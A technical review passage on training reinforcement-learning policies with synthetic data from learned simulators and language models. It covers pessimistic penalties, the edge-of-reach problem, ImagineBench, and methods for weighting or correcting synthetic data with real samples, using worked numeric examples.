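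Finding the faults is harder. On 100 sampled attempts, WildAWM's scripts agreed with the majority of three language model judges in 95 cases. The judges are an imperfect standard, since two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, disagreed in 11% of cases. If a script and the judges are wrong in the same way about what the task requires, this check will not reveal the error.

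## Making the policy distrust uncertain predictions

A developer can find and correct a faulty line in a simulator written as code, but not in a language model. An alternative is to leave the predictions as they are and change the training so that predictions with little evidence behind them count for less, an approach called pessimism. Training then maximises a deliberately low estimate of value instead of the generator's own estimate. If the low estimate never exceeds the true value, a policy that scores 10 on it has a true value of at least 10, however wrong the generator is.

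The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded samples. Training collects no new data from the environment, so if the model overrates an action, no real result corrects the error.

### A penalty on the reward

The simplest form of pessimism subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy on

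r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u measures how uncertain the model is about the action's result, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the quit-smoking app can send one of three messages, and u is a limit on how far each predicted reward may be off:

| Message | Predicted reward | u | Penalised, λ = 1 | Penalised, λ = 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
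| Familiar | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Slightly changed | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Untested | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Without a penalty, the app sends the untested message and earns 0.45. With a λ of 1, it sends the slightly changed message and earns 0.60, the best available. With a λ of 2, it returns to the familiar message and earns 0.50, because the larger penalty rules out the better one. Any λ between 0.6 and 1.5 makes the app choose the best message, but the developer can't find that range without knowing the true rewards.

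The same method covers errors in the next state. As shown earlier, the error in a policy's value is a sum of one-step errors over the states that the policy visits in the generator. Yu, Thomas and colleagues subtract an upper bound on each one-step error from the reward at that step, so the penalised value can't exceed the true one. They also prove that the resulting policy's true value is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's total penalty. The policy that produced the recorded data should have a small penalty, because the model is accurate where it has data. Training should therefore produce a policy not much worse than that one.

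The proof requires a large λ. If u bounds the total variation distance, λ has to be γR_max/(1 − γ), which is 10.8 in the push example. The true transition error for pushing is 0.2, so the penalty would subtract 2.16 from each push's predicted reward of 1.2, and the app would correctly stop pushing. But any λ above 1 would be enough to stop it. With a λ of 10.8, the app would also reject a harmless push unless the developer could show that its transition error was below 0.019.

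In practice, nobody has a proven limit on the error. MOPO trains several neural networks on the recorded data. Each network predicts an average outcome and a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. The developer sets λ by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in such methods as disagreement between the networks, which reflects only what the model does not know. MOPO's measure also includes the environment's randomness, so it can penalise an action with variable results even when the model has learned how they vary.

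Yu, Thomas and colleagues tested the penalty on 12 sets of recorded robot movements from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO averaged 36.7. It builds on MBPO, which uses short rollouts from real states and averaged 23.5. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 sets. On the remaining set, which mixed expert and weaker runs of a one-legged robot, MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and simply imitating the data scored 111.9.

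The method is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to train policies for real robots.

### Stopping at the edge of the known

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020), published at about the same time, replaces the gradual penalty with a boundary. It trains four networks on the same data, each with different starting weights and a different data order. If any two of their predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold, the action counts as unknown. Taking an unknown action in the model leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.

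In the message example, a threshold of 0.2 on u would exclude only the untested message, and the app would make the best choice. A threshold of 0.05 would also exclude the slightly changed message. MOPO's penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the rollout at the first uncertain step.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that the loss from this caution depends on how soon the best policy would take an unknown action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss if it first takes one after 20 steps is at most 12% of the loss if it takes one immediately. They also compared MOReL with training in the same kind of model without the boundary. The policy trained without the boundary learned well at first, but on three of the four robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With MOReL, real performance improved almost steadily,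 and the policy's value in the model never rose far above its real value.

A simpler method ends the rollout and gives no further reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in uncertain regions and shows that it amounts to a MOReL-style model with a HALT state worth zero. This is pessimistic only if continuing would normally be worth more than zero. If a web agent receives a small penalty for every click and rarely finishes its task, ending the rollout early looks better than continuing, and the policy may learn to seek out uncertain pages.

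### Lower values for imagined actions

Both methods depend on a good measure of uncertainty. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, checked MOPO's measure against the model's true error on two tasks that required movements absent from the data, and found that it predicted the error poorly. Their method doesn't estimate uncertainty at all. It lowers the estimated values of actions that are more common in the model's rollouts than in the real data, and raises the values of those that are more common in the real data. At each update, the value of an action changes by

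−β(ρ − d)/d_f

where ρ is the action's share of the model's rollouts, d is its share of the real data, d_f is its share of the mixture used for training, and β sets the strength. Suppose the mixture is half real and half generated. An action that makes up 10% of the rollouts and never occurs in the data loses 2β. One that makes up 5% of the rollouts and 10% of the data gains 0.67β. An action that is equally common in both keeps its value.

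In one task, the recorded data came from a robot arm that had learned to open a door, and the new policy had to close it. COMBO succeeded in 98.3% of attempts, MOPO in 65.8% and MOReL in 42.9%. However, COMBO's penalty depends on how rare an action is in the data, so it lowers the value of a rare action just as much when the model's prediction is correct as when it is wrong.

COMBO also reduces the need to tune settings such as λ by testing policies in the real environment, a common practice that defeats the purpose of learning offline. Yu, Kumar and colleagues chose COMBO's settings from the recorded data alone, picking those that gave imagined actions the lowest values relative to real ones.

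### Failure with a perfect model

These methods can do much worse with a perfect model than with a learned one, which suggests that model error is not their main problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties disappear and all the methods that rely on them become the same. On the mixed recordings of the one-legged robot, the score of a leading method fell from 112.6 to 6.1. It fell by more than 90% on all three datasets from a two-legged robot, but hardly changed on two of the three from a running robot called HalfCheetah.

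Short rollouts cause this overestimation. Suppose an agent practises in a simulated shop with three-step rollouts that start from recorded pages, and a refund page is at least three steps from every recorded page. A rollout can reach the refund page only as its last state. Training uses the refund page's estimated value to update the page before it, but no sample starts from the refund page, so nothing corrects its arbitrary initial estimate. If that estimate is too high, the policy learns to go to the refund page, and bootstrapping passes the overestimate back to earlier pages.

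Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states. In a small test environment where training had collapsed, they supplied the correct values for these states alone, 0.4% of the states seen in training, and the problem disappeared. The correct values are unknown in real use, so their practical remedy trains many value estimates in parallel and uses the lowest one for the next state. The estimates agree where training has corrected them and differ where it has not, so using the lowest reduces the value mainly where it is uncorrected. This method scored 107.2 on the mixed recordings with the exact simulator and 110.1 with the learned model.

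This finding suggests that the penalties in earlier successes may have worked largely by keeping policies away from edge-of-reach states, since those states lie far from the data, where uncertainty tends to be high. In the unpenalised runs, the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10, but estimated values grew so large that explaining them would have required rewards of around 100 million. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a penalty corrects model error.

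Sims and colleagues caution that learned models for these benchmarks are so accurate that there is little error to correct. Language models that simulate software are often much less accurate. The edge-of-reach problem can arise when a language-model policy trains on short branches with a learned estimate of later rewards, but not when it trains on complete attempts without bootstrapping.

### Capping and filtering imagined data

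Newer methods try to use more of the model's predictions. *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to predict the result of an unrecorded action one step ahead, then calculates the action's value in the usual way. The method caps this value at the highest value of any recorded action in the same state, give or take a small constant. It leaves values below the cap unchanged, so it does not lower the value of every unfamiliar action.

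If the familiar message is the only recorded one in the example, the cap gives both new messages a value of 0.50. The untested message now ties with the others despite its large overestimate, but the app can't identify the slightly changed message as the best. The policy can still improve on the recorded behaviour by combining good actions from different recordings. Using single-step predictions also keeps errors from compounding along a rollout, although the next state's value may still be wrong.

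Filtering can be applied to whole trajectories. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Guaranteed and Reward-Seeking Sequence Modeling for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a cleaning robot that pushes a chair into a passage. A model that sees only the present step may later let the robot pass through the chair. Their generator reads the whole sequence and extends it backwards from a recorded state. A separate network, trained to reconstruct real steps, tries to reconstruct each generated step. The program stops generating when a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors passes a threshold based on the largest error for real data. The paper calls this sum "cumulative reliability", although a higher sum means a less reliable trajectory.

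On a medium-sized maze, adding the filtered trajectories raised the score of an existing offline algorithm from 18.2 to 55.3. A second test used a week of records from a food-delivery platform, where a policy assigns orders to riders. The platform required the policy's choices to match past ones in 65–90% of cases. The policy trained with filtered trajectories stayed in this range for every listed number of orders per rider, while each of four rival methods left it at least once. But the policy trained without any generated data also stayed in the range, so in this comparison the filter prevented harm but showed no benefit.

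This kind of filter would probably be less useful for text, because it detects steps that look unlike real ones, and a language model's wrong answers are often well formed.

### What uncertainty means for a language model

A small network that predicts robot movements can output a standard deviation for each number, but a language model outputs text, so a developer has to decide what counts as uncertainty about it.

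Many language models can output the probability of each word they write. The probability of a whole page is a poor measure of whether its facts are right, because it also depends on the choice of wording. If a model gives each of 200 words a probability of 0.99, the page has a probability of only 13%, even if every alternative states the same facts in other words. The probability of a single decisive word, such as "accepted" or "declined", is more useful, but it can be well below 1 even when the model is right. If a payment succeeds 70% of the time, a probability of 0.7 is correct and is no reason for a penalty.

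Differences in wording don't affect repeated sampling if a program extracts the facts from each sample and compares only those. But variation among the samples still combines the environment's randomness with the model's uncertainty about the environment. Seven successes in ten samples could come from a model that has learned the true odds or from one with little basis for its predictions.

Paraphrasing the prompt helps to separate the two. If three paraphrases each lead to success in 70% of samples, the variation probably reflects randomness that the model predicts in the environment. If they lead to success in 100%, 100% and 10% of samples, the overall rate is still 70%, but the answer depends on the wording, which is a reason to distrust it. The developer should therefore base the penalty on the differences between the paraphrases' averages and ignore the scatter within each. Using several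 language models instead of several paraphrases works the same way but requires running all of them at every step.

Disagreement between models is good evidence that at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose five models predict whether an action succeeds, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous prediction is wrong only 0.1% of the time. If half of each model's errors instead come from a misconception that all five share, a unanimous prediction is wrong 17% of the time, and adding more models with the same misconception would not help.

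Language models are likely to share errors because they learn from much the same public text, and some of them train on the output of others. In EnvSimBench's wildlife sightings example, three models made the same mistake about latitudes, so a penalty based on their disagreement would have been zero.

The networks in MOReL also learn from the same data, but they share no prior knowledge. Where data are missing, their different starting weights tend to produce different guesses, like the many curves that fit a few points in the PILCO example, but language models can all give the same plausible answer. If they all wrongly assume that a coach's message motivates people immediately, they will agree most closely on a prediction that needs a penalty. Training makes this worse, because a policy that maximises penalised reward favours actions whose uncertainty is underestimated as well as those whose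 reward is overestimated.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning from Tutorial Books via Understanding, Rehearsing and Introspecting*, applied MOPO's penalty to data from a language model. The model used football manuals to generate 75,000 steps of a football video game, starting from 7,500 recorded states. The researchers trained small networks on the generated steps and penalized each reward by the largest standard deviation the networks predicted. The resulting policy won 37% of its matches against the game's built-in opponents.

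The policy trained without the penalty did worse than one trained on only the 7,500 real samples. Adding the penalty made it slightly better than a policy trained on as many real samples as there were imagined ones, though those real samples came from a hand-written player of limited skill. The reported scores are also somewhat too high, because they are averages of the three best versions from each training run.

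The experiment shows that a penalty can make noisy language-model data useful. But the small networks learn only from the language model's output, so they can detect when its predictions are inconsistent but not when they are wrong. If the language model always predicts that a long shot scores, the networks learn this with a small standard deviation, so the penalty is close to zero.

### ImagineBench

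*ImagineBench* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well existing offline algorithms learn from a language model's rollouts. The benchmark has five simulated environments: two robot arms, a running robot, a table of coloured balls and a grid of rooms with keys and doors. In each, a policy receives a plain-language instruction. The real rollouts, at least 16,000 per environment, come from skilled policies carrying out a set of training tasks.

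The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on these rollouts to predict the next state, describe a rollout in words and write a rollout for a given instruction. They then gave it a starting state and a new instruction, and it wrote all the actions and states that followed. The new instructions were rewordings of the training tasks, easy new tasks such as closing a door or window after learning to open one, or hard tasks such as arranging five balls in a line.

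The imagined rollouts became much worse as the tasks became less familiar. These are the results for the grid of rooms:

| Instructions | Rollouts that match the instruction | Steps that are possible | States that are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 88.0% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Easy | 43.8% | 82.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 25.8% | 72.9% | 66.8% |

Pang and colleagues tried seven algorithms, though not all of them in every environment. The simplest was behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the data. Others, including COMBO, keep the policy close to the data or lower the values of actions absent from it. They did not try MOPO or MOReL. Each training batch was half real data and half imagined rollouts, and adding the imagined rollouts generally improved performance on new tasks. Behaviour cloning and two methods without a learned model, BCQ and CQL, did better than COMBO and the others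 on most tasks.

On hard tasks, policies trained with imagined rollouts succeeded 35.44% of the time, compared with 64.37% for policies trained with real rollouts of those tasks. The paper doesn't explain how it averaged the first figure, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. Success on hard tasks was below 10% in three of the five environments, so a simple average of 35.44% would require an average of at least 74% in the other two. Yet the paper describes all the algorithms as struggling with new tasks in one of those two. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but policies trained with real rollouts clearly did better.

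Pang and colleagues see the gap as a reason to develop better algorithms. Part of the gap must come from the data, because in the grid of rooms only a quarter of the hard rollouts follow the instruction, and no algorithm can recover information that the rollouts lack. A newer language model might narrow the gap even with the same algorithms.

These algorithms also use the dataset in a way that suits language-model rollouts poorly. CQL lowers the values of actions that are absent from the dataset, which is sensible when everything in the dataset really happened. In ImagineBench, the dataset includes the language model's rollouts, so CQL does not penalize an imagined step through a locked door. COMBO lowers the values of actions in rollouts from its own small model, but if it treats the whole dataset as real, it raises the values of the language model's actions as well as those of real ones.

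Methods designed for small learned models thus assume that a dataset of real experience exists and that the model's errors show up as uncertainty or as distance from that dataset. Either assumption can fail with a language model. A developer can restore the first by labelling every sample as real or generated and applying the penalty only to the generated ones. The second is harder to restore, because only real outcomes can reveal an error that the language model makes consistently.

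## Combining synthetic samples with a small amount of real data

As well as using a few real samples to reveal the generator's errors, a developer can average those samples with the synthetic ones, use them to correct the predictions, or continue training on them. The main difficulty arises even with averaging, the simplest of these methods, because the right mixture depends on the generator's bias, which nobody knows in advance.

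### The best weight for a synthetic estimate

Suppose a developer wants to know one action's mean reward. There are n real samples with a standard deviation of s, and the generator supplies an estimate with bias b and negligible noise. If the synthetic estimate gets weight w and the real average gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

w²b² + (1 − w)²s²/n

This is smallest when

w = (s²/n) / (s²/n + b²)

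At that weight, the synthetic estimate is worth exactly s²/b² extra real samples, however many real ones there are. With s = 1 and b = 0.2, it is worth 25:

| Real samples | Best synthetic weight | Error with real samples only | Error if b is known | Error if b comes from the same samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.061 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.0050 | 0.0044 | 0.0063 |

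In the last column, the developer estimates b as the difference between the synthetic estimate and the real average, assuming normally distributed errors. This loses much of the benefit with 10 or 25 real samples, and with 200 the result is 25% worse than using no synthetic data. When the real average happens to fall close to the synthetic estimate, the bias looks small, so the formula gives the synthetic estimate too much weight just when the real average is far from the true value. A developer working with many actions can estimate one typical bias from all of them, which is more stable but ignores differences between actions.

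Giving generated samples the same weight as real ones is usually worse than giving them less. The whole synthetic set should count as 25 real samples, which gives it a weight of 0.11 when combined with the 200 real ones. If the developer adds 500 generated samples at full weight, the synthetic weight rises to 0.71, and the error is four times that of the real samples alone. Each of the 500 should instead count as a twentieth of a real sample, or a two-hundredth if the developer generates 5,000.

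The formula also shows that a generator can still be useful after real data have become more accurate than its samples. At the break-even point, which Albers and colleagues put at 40 to 200 real samples per action, the best mixture weights the two sources equally and has half the error of either one alone.

### When starting data hide the best action

A policy that keeps learning after launch should eventually correct a bad synthetic estimate for an action, but only if it tries that action. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) shows how long that can take. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which the best action can depend on the state, and each action earns its reward at once and has no effect on later decisions.

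In their example there are two actions, and the learner uses a standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound). The rule picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of decisions so far and N is the number of samples for that action. The second part is a bonus for actions with few samples, and it makes the learner try them. Suppose action A always earns 0.5 and action B really earns 0.6, but the starting data give B only 0.4. If the learner counts the starting data as real, B already has many samples and gets almost no bonus. The learner keeps choosing A until the logarithm has grown enough to make up the difference of 0.1:

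| Starting samples per action | Decisions before the learner first tries B |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 2,200 |
| 1,000 | about 13,000 |
| 2,000 | about 210,000 |
| 4,000 | about 540 million |

Without any starting data, the learner would try both actions immediately. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, if the starting data are wrong about B by Δ and their number is of the order of 1/Δ³, the wait grows exponentially with 1/Δ. This failure is easy to cause with generated samples, because going from 500 to 4,000 takes little effort and looks like an improvement.

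Their algorithm uses real feedback to choose how much weight to give the starting data. For each of several weights, it trains a policy on the weighted mixture of starting data and real feedback. It then uses the weight whose policies would have done best on the real feedback so far. It makes a small share of decisions at random so that every action keeps getting some real samples. Because the options include giving the starting data zero weight, the algorithm provably does little worse than one that never uses that data. Across hundreds of datasets with various amounts of bias, the version with eight possible weights did better overall than the version with two, and better than learning from either source alone.

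Another remedy is to reduce the weight of old data over time. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) does this in a system that decides which language model should answer each prompt. Past samples lose 0.3% of their weight per step, so after 1,000 steps the starting data keep only 5% of their original weight. In the example with 4,000 starting samples, this would cut the wait for B from 540 million decisions to about 1,000. The drawback is that real samples lose weight at the same rate, so their combined weight never exceeds that of about 333 new samples.

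### Weighting predictions by their recent accuracy

The weight could also follow the language model's record. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, have GPT-4o-mini predict the rewards of the actions that the learner did not choose. The learner adds these predictions to its data as fractional samples. Before each real result comes in, the model also predicts the reward of the chosen action. The squared errors e of those predictions feed a running average E, which sets the weight w of the next fractional samples:

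E ← 0.95E + 0.05e

w = 0.3 × exp(−10E)

They tested this on news recommendation, where each round offers a user five articles and the reward is 1 if the user clicks on the chosen one. Regret is the reward lost compared with always making the best choice, so here it counts missed clicks over 100 rounds:

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| No language model | 32 |
| Generic prompt, constant weight of 0.1 | 35 |
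| News prompt, constant weight of 0.1 | 26 |
| News prompt, weight based on accuracy | 33 |

The paper's headline result, a 19% reduction in regret, therefore comes from the constant weight. The accuracy-based weight did slightly worse than using no language model. Pershin and colleagues think it reduced the model's influence too much, but that doesn't fit their report that E settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which gives a weight of 0.13 to 0.18, more than the constant 0.1.

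Squared error is also a poor measure here. Only about 38% of rounds contain a clicked article, so the average article has a click rate of about 8%. Predicting 8% for every article would give an error of about 0.07, in the same range as the language model's, but would not help choose which article to show.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the weighting rule. The news prompt listed the user's recent reading and asked for the probability of a click on each candidate. The generic prompt asked what reward each unchosen action would have earned, and the model tended to give middling answers. The generic prompt also included the last five real outcomes, so including real results in a prompt doesn't guarantee better predictions.

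In a second task, the learner had to decide which mushrooms to eat. The generic prompt raised regret from 265 to 295, and adding the mushrooms' features to the history raised it to 365. The model switched between predicting a large loss and a gain for the same action.

Each of these results comes from a single run of 100 rounds. In the news task, random choice would have a regret of about 30, so the learner without a language model had learned almost nothing by the end. The best method's advantage is six clicks. A constant weight would also become a problem in a longer run. Each round adds one real sample and four predictions weighted at 0.1 each, so predictions always make up 29% of the evidence, although the best share falls towards zero as real samples accumulate.

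### Correcting predictions with real errors

Weighting accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. A different method removes the bias by measuring it. The developer averages the generator's predictions over many cases, then adds the average difference between real and predicted rewards in the cases with real results:

estimate = (average of f over M cases) + (average of r − f over n real cases)

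Here f is the predicted reward and r the real one. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. If the generator is a point too high everywhere, the first average is a point too high and the second subtracts that point. The cancellation works for any pattern of errors, provided the real cases are a random sample of the same population. For separate sets of cases, the variance is

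Var(f)/M + Var(r − f)/n

Predictions take little compute, so M can be large, which makes the first term small. The method is then more precise than the real average whenever r − f varies less than r. For example, the average of 100 real effort ratings with a standard deviation of 2.75 has a standard error of 0.275. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the real ratings and a standard deviation of 1.65, the standard error falls to 0.22, as if there were 156 real ratings. If the predictions vary as much as the ratings but are unrelated to them, it rises to 0.39. If the generator predicts the same effort for everyone, the corrected estimate equals the real average. The generator therefore has to predict some of the differences between people to improve the estimate, even if its predictions are right on average.

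To evaluate a new policy from records of an old one, the real cases also need reweighting, because the old policy chose different actions. The doubly robust estimator does this. For N recorded decisions it averages

f(s, π) + ρ[r − f(s, a)]

where f(s, π) is the new policy's predicted reward in state s. The ratio ρ is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The estimator is correct on average if either the old policy's probabilities or the predictions are right, hence its name. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, give its variance when the probabilities are known and the predictions come from separate data:

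N × variance = Var[v(s)] + E[Var(ρ(R − f))] + E[ρ²σ²]

Here v(s) is the new policy's true average reward in state s, R is the true average reward of an action, and σ² is the variance of individual rewards around R.

In the smoking trial, about 20% of the samples involved feedback. Suppose feedback was assigned at random and the developer wants to evaluate a policy that always sends it. Then ρ is 5 for the samples with feedback and 0 for the others, and the last term is 0.2 × 25σ² = 5σ², or about 38. If the generator's predictions for feedback are one point too high, the middle term adds only 4. The error no longer biases the estimate, and it increases the variance by only about a tenth. But even a perfect generator would leave the last term unchanged, and that term would be 100σ² if the old policy had sent feedback 1% of the time.

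If the old policy never took an action, there is no real result to correct the prediction. The estimate then includes the full prediction error for that action, multiplied by how often the new policy takes it. In the earlier example of three messages, the generator predicted 0.80 for the untested message, which really earned 0.45. A doubly robust estimate for a policy that always sends this message would still be 0.35 too high. The correction is therefore weakest for untested actions, which are the ones a developer most wants a generator to predict.

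### Predictions for actions that nobody took

A counterfactual annotation is a prediction of what would have happened in a recorded case if the person had received a different action. Even a correct annotation can bias a policy's estimated value if the developer adds it to the data as another sample. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) gives an example with two equally common states. Every action earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so every policy is worth 0.5. The data contain one real sample from each state, plus one correct annotation for the state that earns 1. Counting the annotation as a third sample makes that state appear twice as common as the other, and the estimate for a new policy becomes 2/3.

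Their solution splits the weight of each real sample between its real outcome and its annotations, so that each recorded case still counts once. They tested it in a simulator of sepsis treatment, with 50 datasets of 1,000 patient episodes each. The simulator supplied the annotations, in place of a clinician's estimates of total future reward. With exact annotations, the typical error in estimating a policy's value fell from 0.113 to 0.013. Adding the same annotations as extra samples instead raised the error from 0.113 to 0.128.

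Exact annotations are hard to get in a sequence of decisions because future reward depends on the policy that makes the later decisions. A clinician is more likely to predict the outcome under current practice. With such annotations, the error was 0.070, and an adjustment based on a model fitted to the recorded data reduced it to 0.028.

*CANDOR* considers wrong annotations in problems with a single decision. Annotations can go into the predictions f, the correction, or both. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues prove that wrong annotations leave the estimate unbiased only if they go into f alone. If they also enter the correction, the method treats them as real results, and their errors pass into the estimate. However, using annotations only in f requires the old policy to have taken every action that the new policy might take, so a developer has to choose between protection against wrong annotations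 and information about untried actions.

Another test used hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip, with OpenAI's o1 predicting the potassium level after a different dose. With 100 annotations, the safe version had the lowest error of all the methods. More annotations helped at first and then made little difference. The versions that put annotations into the correction stayed inaccurate.

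*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) extended this to five language models and to sodium as well as potassium. The models predict a laboratory value, and a formula turns it into a reward. When the recorded patients had received low doses and the new policy gave high ones, annotations cut the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The improvement levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, once every dose was well represented. Averaging the predictions of o1 and o3-mini worked less well than using o1 alone.

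The potassium result is less impressive than it looks because the reward, which is 1 within the normal range, falls off very slowly outside it. With a normal range starting at about 3.5, a dangerously low value of 2.5 still gets a reward of 0.92, so a model that always predicted a normal result would be nearly right. Sodium is the better test, because the same formula gives a level of 120 a reward of almost zero. *APRIL* also leaves out the correction based on real errors because the old policy's probabilities were unknown, so any consistent error in the annotations remains. In both hospital studies, the reference value came from a different group of patients, so some of the measured error may reflect differences between the groups.

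Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out how many annotations to collect for the safe version when each one counts as much as a real reward. Suppose the old policy rarely takes an action, and annotations are as noisy as real rewards. With n real rewards, the best number of annotations is then about

nσ² / (2b²n − σ²)

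if the denominator is positive, and otherwise as many as possible. For σ = 1 and b = 0.2, more annotations always help with 10 real rewards. With 25 real rewards the best number is 25, and with 200 it is 13. If the annotations have more than twice the variance of real rewards, the first few do harm, and only a large batch with little bias can help.

They tested the method on records from an online maths tutor. Three small language models predicted how long students would take to answer, and a formula converted the time into a reward. Choosing annotations with this theory reduced the squared error by 8.5% compared with using none. But the calculation needs each model's bias, which the researchers estimated from 20 real rewards for each of 1,000 combinations of student type and problem type. In the comparison, the method without annotations did not use these 20,000 real rewards. Most developers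 with that much real data would do better to use it directly.

### Real data in longer tasks

On a website or in a conversation, a wrong prediction changes all the later states, so correcting an average reward is not enough. Putting real examples in the generator's prompt is the easiest option, but Albers and colleagues found no clear improvement in the resulting policies.

Fine-tuning on real transitions can correct more, though the training objective matters. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains one language model both to predict the next state and to act. For prediction, it uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the predicted state is close enough in meaning to the real one. On household tasks in ALFWorld, this raised the model's success at acting from 13.0% to 32.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the exact text of the same transitions lowered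 it to 2.8%. After further training with real task rewards, the model first trained with reinforcement learning reached 87.9% and the fine-tuned one reached 80.4%, compared with 81.0% for task rewards alone. The policy never trained on generated transitions, so these results don't measure how good a generator either method would produce. They do suggest that a developer who uses one model both to generate transitions and to act should check that fine-tuning has not damaged its ability to act.

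The developer can also train on synthetic data and then switch to real data, as DreamGym did with a final phase of 5,000 real steps. Suppose the synthetic phase leaves an estimate with bias b that counts as k real samples. After n real samples for the same action, the remaining bias is

b × k/(k + n)

With k = 25 and n = 200, a ninth of the bias is left. If half of every training batch stays synthetic, half of the bias is permanent. Switching to real data works only if the policy still tries the actions that the generator undervalued, and in the example from Zhang and colleagues it doesn't.

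*Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (Duong, Yang and Zhang, 2025) offers some evidence for training in two phases. In its method, LORO, a small language model chooses the actions for the first ten episodes of a control task. A conventional algorithm trains on the recorded steps, then keeps learning from its own attempts. On six simple tasks, including balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, LORO did better than learning from scratch, with up to four times the total reward. Training on the first ten episodes and then discarding them worked better than mixing them with later data. Data from random actions did not help in the same way.

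The environment produced every transition and reward in LORO, so the language model could choose a bad action but could not generate its result. This makes LORO a safer way to use a language model when collecting real steps is practical. It also means the experiment doesn't show whether the same two phases would work with generated outcomes.

Another option keeps the synthetic transitions but weights each one by how realistic it is. H2O, which Niu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Simulator* (2022), combines a fixed set of real data with a simulator in this way. The ideal weight for a simulated step is

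T(s′ | s, a) / T̂(s′ | s, a)

the real probability of the next state divided by the simulator's. In the push example, the generator has 10% of pushed users disengage, but the true figure is 30%. Samples in which the user disengages get a weight of 3, those in which the user stays get 0.78, and the weighted data have the right rate. H2O also lowers the estimated value of simulated actions where the two sets of probabilities differ most.

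The true probabilities are unknown, so H2O trains two classifiers to tell real steps from simulated ones. The first takes the state, action and next state as input, and the second takes only the state and action. The ratio is the first classifier's odds that a step is real divided by the second's. When outcomes are written as text, such a classifier may learn to recognise the language model's style, and so give low weights to correct outcomes in unusual wording. Weighting also can't restore an outcome that the generator never produces, so if no generated push leads to an uninstall, there is no uninstall sample to give more weight.

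### Pacing synthetic data in robot learning

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the share of synthetic data during training. The generator is a video model, and the policy controls a real robot arm. The system slightly changes a sequence of actions that the robot has performed and generates a video of what would have happened. A separate model classifies the video as a success or a failure. The training data contain a balance of generated successes and failures, which keeps the value estimates from drifting up or down.

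The share of synthetic data is small while the policy's actions are still quite random, and rises to at most 30% as they become less random. On five tasks, such as inserting a block into a hole, this gave an average success rate of 82%, compared with 56% for training on real attempts alone. A policy trained only in the video model that generated the synthetic data reached 69%. Adding synthetic data also reduced the average number of real steps needed from 56,000 to 23,000.

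The weighting formula gives synthetic data less weight as real data accumulate, but it assumes that the generator's bias is fixed. *WorldSample* keeps fitting its generator to the robot's new attempts, so the bias can fall, and the best synthetic weight rises if b² falls faster than 1/n. Adding those attempts to the human demonstrations made the predicted videos far closer to real ones, so raising the synthetic share over time may be justified here. It would not be justified for a prompted language model that never learns from the results. A policy can also settle on particular actions because it has learned to exploit the generator, and the rule would then give it more synthetic data.

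The evidence for pacing is mixed. On the insertion task, the full method succeeded in 95% of attempts. Success fell to 61% without the changing share and to 76% without the balance of successes and failures. With both removed, success was 86%, compared with 63% for real attempts alone. That version trained for 32,000 steps, while the full method trained for 10,000 and the versions missing one part for 12,000 to 18,000, so the success rates are not directly comparable. Most of the gain in final success seems to come from using synthetic data at all, while pacing mainly made training faster.

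### A real test that can reject the synthetic data

Every method in this section can fail without any sign of it in the training data, so the developer needs real results that were not used for training, prompting or choosing the weight. If a policy trained with the synthetic samples does no better than one trained on the real samples alone, the developer can leave out the synthetic samples.

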